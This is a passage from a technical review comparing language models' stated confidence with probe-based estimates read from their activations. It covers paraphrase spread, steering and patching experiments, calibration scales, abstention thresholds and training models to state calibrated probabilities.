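It isn't clear whether a model's output is generally more sensitive to wording than a probe. Two of the studies also measured the probability that the model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether a statement is correct. In the medical study, the AUROC of this probability fell by 0.063 across writing styles, less than the probe's 0.095. In the tests by Haller and colleagues on simple statements, it degraded faster than the probes as the text became less familiar. This probability isn't a stated confidence, though both come from the model's output. Neither result suggests that it is safe to rely on the output instead of a probe when the wording changes.

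### Reporting the spread across paraphrases

Nobody can remove the effect of wording completely, but it's fairly cheap to measure:

1. Fix the template. Write down the exact system instruction, question format and confidence scale, and the layer and token position the probe reads.
2. Under that template, collect labelled answers, train the probe and fit separate calibration maps for the probe and the stated confidence. Then freeze all three.
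3. Write several paraphrases of the new question and check that they keep its meaning.
4. Run each paraphrase through the template, and record the answer, the probe's probability and the stated confidence.
5. Count the paraphrases that changed the answer. For the rest, report the spread in probability points beside the original estimate.

Here is an invented result for the running example. The stated numbers are the model's own, before any calibration.

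| Wording | Same answer? | Probe score | Calibrated probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase 1 | yes | 2.4 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase 2 | yes | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase 3 | yes | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase 5 | no | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

One could report the probe's estimate as "0.65, ranging from 0.48 to 0.69 across wordings with the same answer; one paraphrase in five changed the answer". The stated confidence ranges from 0.70 to 0.90. The original 5-point gap between 0.65 and 0.70 is much smaller than either range, so it doesn't justify calling the model overconfident. Adding paraphrases tends to widen a range, so the standard deviation (8 points here for the probe) is better for comparing questions with different numbers of paraphrases.

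The average over the wordings that kept the answer is 0.60, which may well be a better estimate than 0.65. But the calibration map came from single wordings, and averages are less spread out than single values. Using averages therefore requires computing them for the labelled questions too and fitting a new map.

One can test whether a new wording pushes the whole scale up or down by paraphrasing some of the labelled questions as well, since the spread on one question can't show this. Suppose the probe's average probability on those questions is 0.60 under the original wording and 0.50 under the new one, while the model gets 60 percent right both times. The map is about ten points too low for the new wording, and adjusting its constant b would correct the average. If the average stays at 0.60 while individual probabilities move up and down, no adjustment to the map will help, and the spread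 is part of the uncertainty.

If the frozen probe ranks the paraphrased questions badly, refitting it on them helps locate the fault. If the refitted probe does well on test cases that can distinguish correctness from other labels, the information is still in the activations, and training on several wordings should help. In the medical study, training on all four styles raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.06 and lowered it on textbook statements by at most 0.03. If the refitted probe also does badly, the new wording has probably made right and wrong answers harder to separate, and it's better to go back to the original template than to keep adjusting the probe.

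A narrow spread doesn't show that the probability is right, since a firm misconception can survive every paraphrase.

For the AI that reports an experimental effect with 70 percent confidence, rewording the original assignment takes much more work than rewording the final request for a number, because the AI would have to do the research again. It might also run different experiments, so a spread measured by rewording only the final request leaves out any variation caused by the wording of the assignment.

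## Whether the stated number comes from the signal the probe reads

Suppose a calibrated probe gives an answer a 40 percent chance of being right, but the model states 70 percent however the question is worded. The model may contain a single estimate, which the probe reads correctly and the stated number distorts. Or it may compute two signals, with the probe reading one and the stated number accurately reflecting the other.

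If the stated number is a distorted copy of the probe's signal, agreement between the two is weak confirmation, because a mistake in the signal affects both. If the stated number comes from a separate signal, each signal may contain information the other lacks, and agreement is stronger confirmation.

Sarfati and colleagues favour the view that the stated confidence is a distorted copy of the signal the probe reads, and they describe overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. Their results for the forecasting model fit this view, since the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC and differed mainly in scale. But two sources can have the same AUROC and still make mistakes on different forecasts. To find out where the stated number comes from, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the number changes too.

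### Tracing the number through Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contains a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions that list the ten confidence classes, and a final colon. The model then names a class. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence at that colon or earlier. Activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions, which come later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before reading the instructions.

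They began with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's output. To get the vector, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector reflects stated confidence, not correctness. Adding the vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

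In a second experiment, called patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, so the model no longer had information about its answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. If the confidence had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3 percent recovery would bring it back to about 0.24.

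To test whether the activation at the line break stores only the content of the answer, the researchers copied it from one question to another. When they copied it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question had less effect.

Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than blocking a control token did. In a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed 21 percent of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 percent, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that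 information about confidence moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

The information can also reach the colon by other routes. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passes through the hundred or more tokens in between. When the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the answer, 70 percent of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40 percent still changed. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, replacing the activation at the line break with an average had no effect, although patching and swapping still worked. Information about confidence was also present throughout the model's written reasoning, so the colon could get it from there.

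Kumaran and colleagues call storage and later retrieval the dominant route in the settings they studied. The swap experiment is good evidence that the route exists, but "dominant" seems too strong given a recovery of 24 percent.

### What the stored signal contains

The stored signal is more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues calculated six such summaries, including the average and the lowest probability, which together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent at the best layer. That 38 percent depends on how one fits the regression, since another of their analyses explained about 75 percent from the same position.

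The model's ratings also vary with the prompt. Its ratings of the same answers under two versions of the prompt correlated at only 0.63. So an imperfect match between a probe and one stated number is not enough to show that they come from different signals.

These experiments find a signal that helps produce the stated number, but they don't show that a correctness probe reads the same signal. Probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence even from the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no detectable effect on the rating.

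*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* suggests that the stored signal is more closely related to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In Gemma 4 31B, probes that read the position just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The directions for the decision and for correctness were roughly at right angles.

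A simpler explanation is that the model estimates its chance of being right and withholds the answer when the estimate is below some cutoff. The estimate would then predict the decision to withhold better than it predicts correctness, even if it contained no other information. To test this, the paper removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

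That is fairly good evidence that stated confidence has a component unrelated to correctness, if token probabilities capture most of the information about correctness in the stated number. The link to the decision may not hold for small models. In the audit of five small Qwen2.5 models, higher stated percentages went with slightly more passing, the opposite of what this account predicts.

On this account, the 40 and 70 percent in the opening example could both be accurate measures of different things. That wouldn't make the stated 70 percent right, because the AI was asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

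### Two measures from one activation

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to predict two measures of confidence from the same activations. They gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions and recorded its activations at the last token before it chose an answer. One measure was the confidence the model stated when prompted separately afterwards. The other was the calibrated probability of the token for the chosen option. The table shows how much of the variance in each measure the activations explained at the best layer, and how much they added to a prediction from the other measure.

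| | Stated confidence | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | 39% | 58% |
| Added to the other measure | 27 points | 45 points |

The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models tested. Adding either measure to the activations improved the prediction of the other by less than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. Each measure also helped predict when the models declined to answer, including when the prompt set a confidence threshold.

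"One state" means one vector of several thousand numbers, which could easily hold two unrelated signals. A patient's medical record can predict both height and blood pressure, even though they aren't partial measures of one underlying quantity. The result therefore fits two separate signals about as well as it fits a single rich one. The activations also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

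These results appear to conflict with the trivia experiments, where the token before the answer predicted only about 20 percent of the variance in stated confidence and steering there had no effect. The four options probably explain much of the difference, because the multiple-choice prompt lists them before that token. At the last token of the question, before the options, the activations barely predicted either measure. The signal behind the stated number seems to form once the model has a candidate answer to assess.

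### Why right angles don't prove separate signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence. They trained one linear probe to predict empirical accuracy, the share of 50 attempts at a question that were right, using a prompt that asked only for a solution. They trained another to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked only for a rating. On test questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55 percent of the variance in empirical accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence.

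The cosine similarity between the two lists of weights was below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it says it is.

The inference doesn't follow from the cosine alone, because probes with orthogonal weights can have closely correlated outputs. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, which have a correlation of 0.9 across answers. A probe with weights (1, 0) returns x, and a probe with weights (0, 1) returns y. The weights are at right angles, but the outputs have a correlation of 0.9. In general,

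covariance of the two scores = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the activation's entries. Orthogonal weights guarantee uncorrelated scores only if all the entries have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Real activations are nothing like that.

Noise in the fitted weights also pushes the cosine towards zero. If each probe has a cosine of only 0.2 with the direction it is meant to estimate, and their errors are independent, two probes for exactly the same direction will have a cosine of about 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Comparing the weights of two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions can reveal this problem. If their cosine is also close to zero, a low cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes is little evidence that they read different directions.

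Orthogonal weights don't rule out shared structure, so Miao and Ungar tested for it in an appendix. They found ten directions that help predict accuracy and ten that help predict stated confidence. The highest correlation between any combination of accuracy scores and any combination of confidence scores was 0.40, and in most layers the maximum was between 0.23 and 0.36. They also removed all ten directions for one target from the activations and tried to predict the other. Stated confidence remained 96 to 99 percent as predictable as before, and accuracy 72 to 96 percent.

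The low correlation between the probes' outputs is much better evidence than the cosine that the two signals are mostly separate in this model, but it doesn't explain why. If a model's stated confidence hardly follows its accuracy, good probes for the two must have weakly correlated outputs, however the model produces the stated number. The low correlation is therefore partly a result of the stated number being uninformative about accuracy.

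Miao and Ungar call the problem a readout failure, in which the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating a number. Their results suggest that the stated number comes largely from another source, rather than being a distorted report of the accuracy signal. They also show that the accuracy probe can be used to steer the stated number, but that doesn't mean the model normally bases the number on the accuracy signal.

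### Solving and rating in one prompt

The relationship also depends on what the prompt asks for. Miao and Ungar calculated a second confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for questions with low stated confidence from the average for questions with high stated confidence. They calculated a second accuracy direction the same way, using questions with low and high accuracy. The cosine between these two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 at layer 15 when it asked the model to rate and solve the problem.

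The 0.26 doesn't contradict the earlier value of under 0.04. A difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two groups of questions, such as their topic or length, but a fitted probe can give little weight to features that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to its target.

Miao and Ungar call the reversal "reasoning contamination". They suggest that working on hard problems produces strong activations, which inflate the model's stated confidence on those problems. The timing makes this doubtful, because under the prompt they print, the model gives its rating before solving the problem, and they take the activations at the end of the prompt. The reversal therefore appears before the model starts writing its solution, so at most the instruction to solve the problem could have caused it.

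The effect also doesn't seem to be a general feature of prompts that ask for both. In the factual-question tests described earlier, Qwen3-14B reasoned, answered and stated its confidence in one response, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.83. If confidence and accuracy had been strongly opposed, the AUROC would have been below 0.5. Those tests asked for the rating after the answer, which may be part of the reason for the difference. Anyone can check for the effect by measuring the AUROC of the stated number under both kinds of prompt, which doesn't require activations.

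### Probes that follow the model's own judgement

The studies so far examine whether the stated number contains what a correctness probe detects. Conversely, the probe can pick up the model's opinion of its answer. This is hard to notice in ordinary data because models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, so a probe for either correctness or the model's opinion would rank most answers correctly.

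Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, focused on right answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu kept questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, took one answer of each kind, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu used only clear judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

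Lu then computed a correctness direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, at the last token of the answer. This calculation used no information about the model's judgements. Lu computed the direction on one subject and applied it to the other. If the direction tracked correctness, the rejected right answers would score above the endorsed wrong ones. In all eight tests, the endorsed wrong answer scored higher in most pairs, from 57 to 87 percent.

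This is a problem for anyone using a probe to check a stated confidence, because a probe can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still give a high probability to a wrong answer that the model is confident in. The same problem may be one reason why, in the multiple-choice test described earlier, a probe gave an average probability of 0.67 to wrong options that the model had picked every time.

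Lu's test is deliberately hard. It covers only questions that the model answers correctly some of the time, and it doesn't measure how often judgement and correctness conflict in normal use. The direction is a difference of averages applied to a new subject, so a probe trained on labels from that subject could do better. The models also gave a yes-or-no judgement, which may not match the percentage they would have stated.

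The two studies read activations at different positions, which may explain why Lu's findings seem to contradict the near-separation that Miao and Ungar found. Miao and Ungar read the end of the prompt, before there is an answer to judge, while Lu read the end of the answer, where the activations can also reflect the model's assessment of that answer. A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore be the more independent check, although it can assess only the question, not the particular answer.

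### Errors that never reach the stated number

A probe can also detect something relevant that appears in neither the stated confidence nor the final answer. In the arithmetic test described earlier, Goel and colleagues' probes detected inserted errors but couldn't predict which errors would make the final answer wrong. When the researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 10, the models' replies collapsed to two extreme values, and answers given one value were wrong about as often as answers given the other. The models without written reasoning never hedged in their 258 responses.

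Goel and colleagues call this "knowing but not saying". The phrase fits the inserted error, which the models could have pointed out, but it fits the stated confidence less well because the probe's signal didn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Even a model that reported the signal perfectly would not have given a useful probability of being correct.

The researchers also tried having the model redo the wrong step. The probe then flagged 32 to 39 percent of the problems instead of 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy didn't improve accordingly. They conclude that the probe can decode the error but that the signal it reads may not cause the wrong answers. The instruction-tuned models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even without an inserted error, so there were few right answers that an error could change to wrong ones.

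### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The studies that intervene on activations agree that stated confidence has an internal basis that can be manipulated. Miao and Ungar steered Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems down to 18 percent and up to 86 percent. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a compact circuit and improves calibration by intervening on it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds similar directions for stated confidence whether three reasoning models use a scale of 0 to 9, a scale of 1 to 100, or the words "low", "medium" and "high". The stated number therefore depends at least partly on this internal basis, though a habit of writing "90" or "95" may also affect it.

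Kumaran and colleagues describe the internal signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while the later study of commitment describes it as readiness to stand by the answer. The two descriptions could be compatible, because a model may be more ready to stand by answers that seem to fit. It is less clear whether a correctness probe reads the same signal, and the answer may depend on the probe's position and training questions. Training a probe on correctness labels does not guarantee that it is independent of the stated number.

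The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Miao and Ungar used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Goel and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion. None of these studies examined activations in models larger than about 32 billion parameters. Tests of outputs alone included much larger models, such as Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek 671B, but they can't show which internal signal produces the stated number.

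Training could change the relationship too. After the ConfTuner training described earlier, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence ranked trivia answers almost as well as the probe did. The fine-tuned model may draw on much of the same information as the probe, but similar AUROCs aren't enough to show that. Testing this would require repeating the same interventions on the fine-tuned model.

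## Whether one scale can hold both numbers

Two numbers can share a scale even if they come from different signals. Mercury and electronic thermometers work differently, but manufacturers can mark both in degrees Celsius by checking them against the same reference, such as melting ice. For a probability that an answer is right, the obvious reference is how often such answers are right. Researchers have also tied confidence to things that are easier to measure, such as how often the model repeats an answer or whether it declines to answer. The conclusion we can draw from a stated 70 percent depends on which reference is used.

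### What a fair comparison needs

The two numbers can be compared only if they refer to the same event. If a probe gives a 0.40 chance that the model will answer a question correctly, and the model states a 70 percent chance that the particular reply it has written is correct, both numbers can be right.

The two numbers also have to come from the same moment, because the model gains information as it works. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* finds that, at most layers, probes trained on activations from after the solution are better calibrated than probes trained on activations from before it. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a certain kind of equation and can check each solution by substituting it back. Half of its solutions pass the check, and 70 percent of those are right, compared with 10 percent of those that fail. A probe applied to the prompt's activations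 returns 40 percent for every equation, while a model that has just seen its solution pass should state 70 percent. The 30-point gap comes from the check and doesn't mean that either number is wrong. Sarfati and colleagues came close to matching both the event and the moment, since they scored the probe and the stated probability on the same forecasts and applied the probe until late in the reasoning.

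The two numbers also have to be calibrated on the same population of questions. If a probe is calibrated on trivia and stated confidence is calibrated on mathematics, both could give 0.70 for an answer, but each figure would refer to a different collection of answers. A change of news source also changes the population. In the forecasting study, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.758 on the original test questions and only 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera, so no map fitted on the original questions could have made them very informative on the new ones. The wording of the request for confidence is part of the population too. Ghosh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use a single prompt template, which amounts to assuming that the number means the same under any other wording.

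Finally, the numbers need a shared unit, so that ten points on one are worth ten points on the other.

### Scores that only rank

Until someone calibrates a probe, its raw scores give only a ranking, so a score of 4.0 is higher than one of 2.0 but not by any known amount. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation, putting corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 although diamond is several times harder. The distance between two values on such a scale has no fixed meaning, because stretching part of the scale would change the distance but keep the ranking. Subtracting a value on one ranking scale from a value on another is even less meaningful.

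A stated 70 percent looks different because it has a unit (seven such answers in ten should be right), but the model may not use the number that way. Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions into ten equal groups by Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. The lowest group averaged 0.68 with 14 percent of the answers right, and the highest averaged 0.99 with 99 percent right. Accuracy rose from each group to the next, but a 31-point difference in stated confidence went with an 85-point difference in accuracy. On these questions, Qwen's percentages behaved more like Mohs hardness, which gives only an order, than like probabilities.

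### Frequency of being right

Calibrating the probe score and the stated confidence on the same labelled answers puts them on a common scale. Each has its own map, which converts a value into an estimate of the share of answers with that value that are right. In the running example, the probe's map converts the score of 2.0 to 0.65. Suppose the model stated 70 percent for 200 of the labelled answers, and 110 of those are right. The map for stated confidence then converts 70 percent to 0.55. The probe's estimate is therefore ten points higher than the calibrated stated confidence, though it is five points lower than the 70 percent the model stated.

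Comparing 0.70 with 0.55 shows that the model overstates its chances when it writes 70 percent, which can be found without a probe. Comparing 0.65 with 0.55 shows that the probe gives this particular answer a higher probability than the calibrated stated confidence does. Comparing 0.65 with the uncalibrated 0.70 mixes the model's general overconfidence with the probe's evidence about this answer. The two can nearly cancel out, as they do here, and leave a small gap that looks like agreement.

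A calibration map can put almost any number on this scale, even one that carries very little information. Kumaran and colleagues, studying when models decline to answer, fitted isotonic maps to the stated confidence of four models on 1,000 questions and tested the maps on another 1,000. For GPT-4o (since superseded), the ECE fell from 0.266 to 0.001, but the AUROC was only 0.546. As with the weakly ranking probe on JudgeBench, the calibrated values must stay mostly near the base rate of 0.64, so a stated 70 percent and a stated 90 percent would mean almost the same thing. The model's token probabilities ranked the same answers better, with an AUROC of 0.746, so it was possible to partly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

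In the running example, when this model states 70 percent on questions like these, it is right about 55 percent of the time. Of the scales considered here, only this one gives a stated 70 percent the meaning most readers would expect. It also requires the most work, since it needs correctness labels from the right population. Even then, neither 0.65 nor 0.55 is the chance that the answer is right given both the probe score and the stated confidence. Estimating that chance requires labelled answers that resemble this one on both.

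### Frequency over repeated samples

Asking the model the same question many times shows how often it gives each answer, without requiring correctness labels. A stated confidence of 70 percent would then mean that the model gives that answer in about seven of ten replies, and a probe trained on agreement between replies could estimate the same share.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a measure that fits this approach, called faithfulness. For each claim in a reply, it compares how decisively the reply expresses the claim with the model's own confidence in it, which researchers often estimate from repeated samples:

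faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a reply makes two claims. It expresses the first with a decisiveness of 0.9, but the model's confidence in it is 0.5. It expresses the second with a decisiveness of 0.7, which matches the model's confidence. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 0.8. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison and found only a moderate correlation between the uncertainty a model expresses in words and its semantic uncertainty, which reflects how much its sampled replies differ in meaning.

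A model can be perfectly faithful, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it repeats an answer, and still be wrong every time. If a firm misconception leads it to give the same wrong answer in ten replies out of ten, a stated confidence of 100 percent matches its repeat rate exactly. In Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice test, every source of confidence, including the probe, had a high average, from 0.65 to 0.89, on the wrong options that Qwen picked in all four orders.

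Repeat rates can also be far too low. On 13 percent of the TriviaQA questions, the probe's average was much higher than the repeat rate. Qwen got 77 percent of its answers to these questions right, but the average repeat rate was only about 0.39. If all right answers to a question counted as the same answer, an accuracy of 0.77 would imply an average repeat rate of at least 0.77², or 0.59. The method of grouping answers must therefore have counted some right answers as different, presumably because their wording differed.

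Repeated sampling is a better way to find contradictions. At most one of several conflicting answers can be right, so a model's probabilities for them shouldn't add up to more than 1. On a third of TriviaQA questions, Qwen's stated confidences in conflicting answers added up to more than 2. Treating two wordings of one answer as a conflict could inflate that figure, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

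If a stated 70 percent matches a repeat rate of 0.7, the model's confidence reflects how stable its answer is, but not necessarily whether the answer is right. A low repeat rate is more informative. If a model states 70 percent for an answer that it gives only twice in ten tries, and the other eight replies contradict it, we have good reason to doubt the 70 percent even without labels.

### Matching percentiles

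Matching percentiles is another way to avoid labelling the stated numbers. This means sorting the stated confidences and the probe's calibrated probabilities separately, then replacing each stated confidence with the probe's value at the same rank. The two sets then have the same distribution, which can be mistaken for calibration.

Suppose a model states 70 percent confidence for a tenth of its answers, 90 percent for three tenths and 95 percent for the rest. A calibrated probe gives 0.15 to a tenth of the answers, 0.55 to three tenths and 0.93 to the rest. Percentile matching converts the stated 70 percent to 0.15, 90 percent to 0.55 and 95 percent to 0.93. If the model and the probe put the same answers in the same groups, the new values are correct. But if stated confidence is unrelated to correctness, each of the model's groups is right 74 percent of the time, and the new value of 0.15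 is 59 points too low. The distributions match in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

Xi and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the values of confidence labels from their order. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B to state confidences from different sources. One copy learned empirical accuracies. A second learned labels with the order of the empirical accuracies but the probe's values, matched by percentile. A third learned labels with the probe's order and the values of the empirical accuracies.

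| Order taken from | Values taken from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | n/a | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Using the probe's values halved the error on the kind of questions used for training but didn't help on other kinds, where most of the improvement came from the probe's ranking. The experiment tested what a model learns from such labels, which isn't quite the same as matching percentiles directly, but the result fits the point that a correct distribution doesn't make up for a wrong ranking.

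Percentiles show how unusual a stated 70 percent is for a given model. For Qwen on TriviaQA, an average of 0.68 was typical of the bottom tenth of questions, so 70 percent is low for that model even though it sounds fairly confident. This could help someone decide which answers to check first. Converting the percentile into a probability of being right still requires labels.

### Behaviour under instructed thresholds

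One can also define confidence by how a model acts on it. Suppose a person tells a model to answer only if it is more than 70 percent confident. If the model follows the instruction exactly, its confidence is 70 percent at the point where it switches from passing to answering.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this in the last phase of their study. Four models had already answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers then gave them the same questions and told them to judge their confidence from 0 to 100 without writing it down. The models were to answer if their confidence was above a threshold T, and to choose a fifth option if it was below. That option passed the question to an all-knowing "oracle" model. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, giving about 11,000 decisions per model.

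The confidence in their analysis is neither a probe's output nor a stated number. It is the token-probability confidence described earlier, adjusted by temperature scaling and measured in the first round, when the model couldn't pass. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the decisions, which one can write as

chance of passing = σ((T − T₅₀) / τ)

T₅₀ = weight × confidence + shift

Here T₅₀ is the indifference threshold, at which the model passes half the time, and τ describes how gradual the switch is. The full formula for T₅₀ also has a term for question difficulty. A weight of 1.0 would mean that the model treats confidence and threshold as commensurate, so that one extra point of confidence offsets one extra point of threshold. For T₅₀ to equal the confidence, the shift and the difficulty term must also add up to zero.

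For GPT-4o, the weight was 1.80 and the shift was −97.6, so its indifference threshold at 80 percent confidence is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold of 80. GPT-4o also switched gradually from answering to passing, with a τ of 31. If the instruction sets the threshold at 70, GPT-4o with 80 percent confidence passes with a probability of σ((70 − 46) / 31), or about 0.68, although it should always answer. Its indifference threshold is about 28 at 70 percent confidence and 82 at 100 percent, so by this formula GPT-4o is too cautious at every level of confidence.

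The table gives the results for all four models. The last column adds the difficulty term for an average question, approximated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Weight | Shift | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence, as reported | The same, for a question of average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | 43 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | 70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | 96 |
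| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 | 62 |

The difficulty term matters a lot for DeepSeek. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got a question right in 20 runs, so leaving the term out amounts to assuming that GPT-4o never got the question right. DeepSeek seems to follow the threshold almost exactly on such questions, but on an average question its indifference threshold is about 96, which means it answers far too readily. A weight close to 1.0 is therefore not enough to show that a model uses its confidence as instructed.

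The weight also depends on how the researchers scaled the confidence. Squeezing all the confidence values into half their range would double the weight without changing the model's behaviour. Temperature scaling squeezed the values a lot here, with a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. The weight can be compared with 1.0 only if the adjusted confidence is a good estimate of how often the model is right, and DeepSeek's still had an ECE of 0.107. The wording of the instruction matters as well. Gemma almost never passed at thresholds below 80 with the prompt used for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose one under which it always passed at a threshold of 100. Its weight of 0.66 may not hold for the other wordings.

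An answer given under a threshold of 70 does not have a 70 percent chance of being right. When GPT-4o's threshold rose by 10 points, the accuracy of the answers it gave rose by only about 1.1 points.

Stated confidence also helps predict these decisions, though for DeepSeek it adds very little to the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues don't report a separate weight for the stated number, but someone could estimate one by putting that number into the same formula, and could do the same with a probe's calibrated probability. The result would show the highest threshold at which the model still acts on an answer with a stated confidence of 70 percent, which is useful to know before letting a model decide when to ask for help. However, this describes the model's policy, which also depends on how heavily the model penalizes mistakes. Two models with the same chance of being right can have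 very different indifference thresholds because one is more cautious.

### Making the model state the probe's value

The remaining approach changes the model so that its stated confidence equals the probe's probability. People who use a model through a text interface can't read its activations, so this approach could give them some of the benefit of a probe.

Xi and colleagues did this by self-distillation, which means training a model on edited versions of its own replies. They sampled 20 replies to each TriviaQA training question and ran the probe on all of them. They replaced the confidence stated in each reply, including any mentioned in its reasoning, with the probe's value. A second model rejected replies whose tone no longer fitted the new number, such as "definitely true" followed by 35. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited replies.

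For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the three other collections. Nearly all of this improvement came from replacing the confidences. When the researchers repeated the training without replacing them, the average ECE on the other collections stayed at 0.522. The trained model's stated confidence was still slightly less well calibrated than the probe, which had an ECE of 0.062 on those collections, so anyone who can read the activations is better off using the probe directly.

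A variant assigned every reply to a question the probe's average for that question. This lowered the ECE further, to 0.099, but made the stated number an estimate for the question rather than for the individual reply.

Training only the final number can leave two different confidences in one reply. ConfTuner trains only the final number. Among replies that also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent of cases after ConfTuner training and in 0.1 percent after self-distillation.

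Miao and Ungar changed the stated number by steering, without retraining the model. Their method has two stages:

1. A probe reads the end of the prompt and estimates the model's empirical accuracy on the question. Isotonic regression calibrates the estimate, which becomes the target.
2. The researchers measure, on separate questions, how the average stated confidence changes with the strength of the steering. For each new question they choose the strength that should produce the target, and steer the model while it states its confidence.

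The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the method doesn't affect its answers. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare the average of 50 steered confidences with the model's accuracy on the question. A single steered confidence, such as "70", could be further from that accuracy, and it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer.

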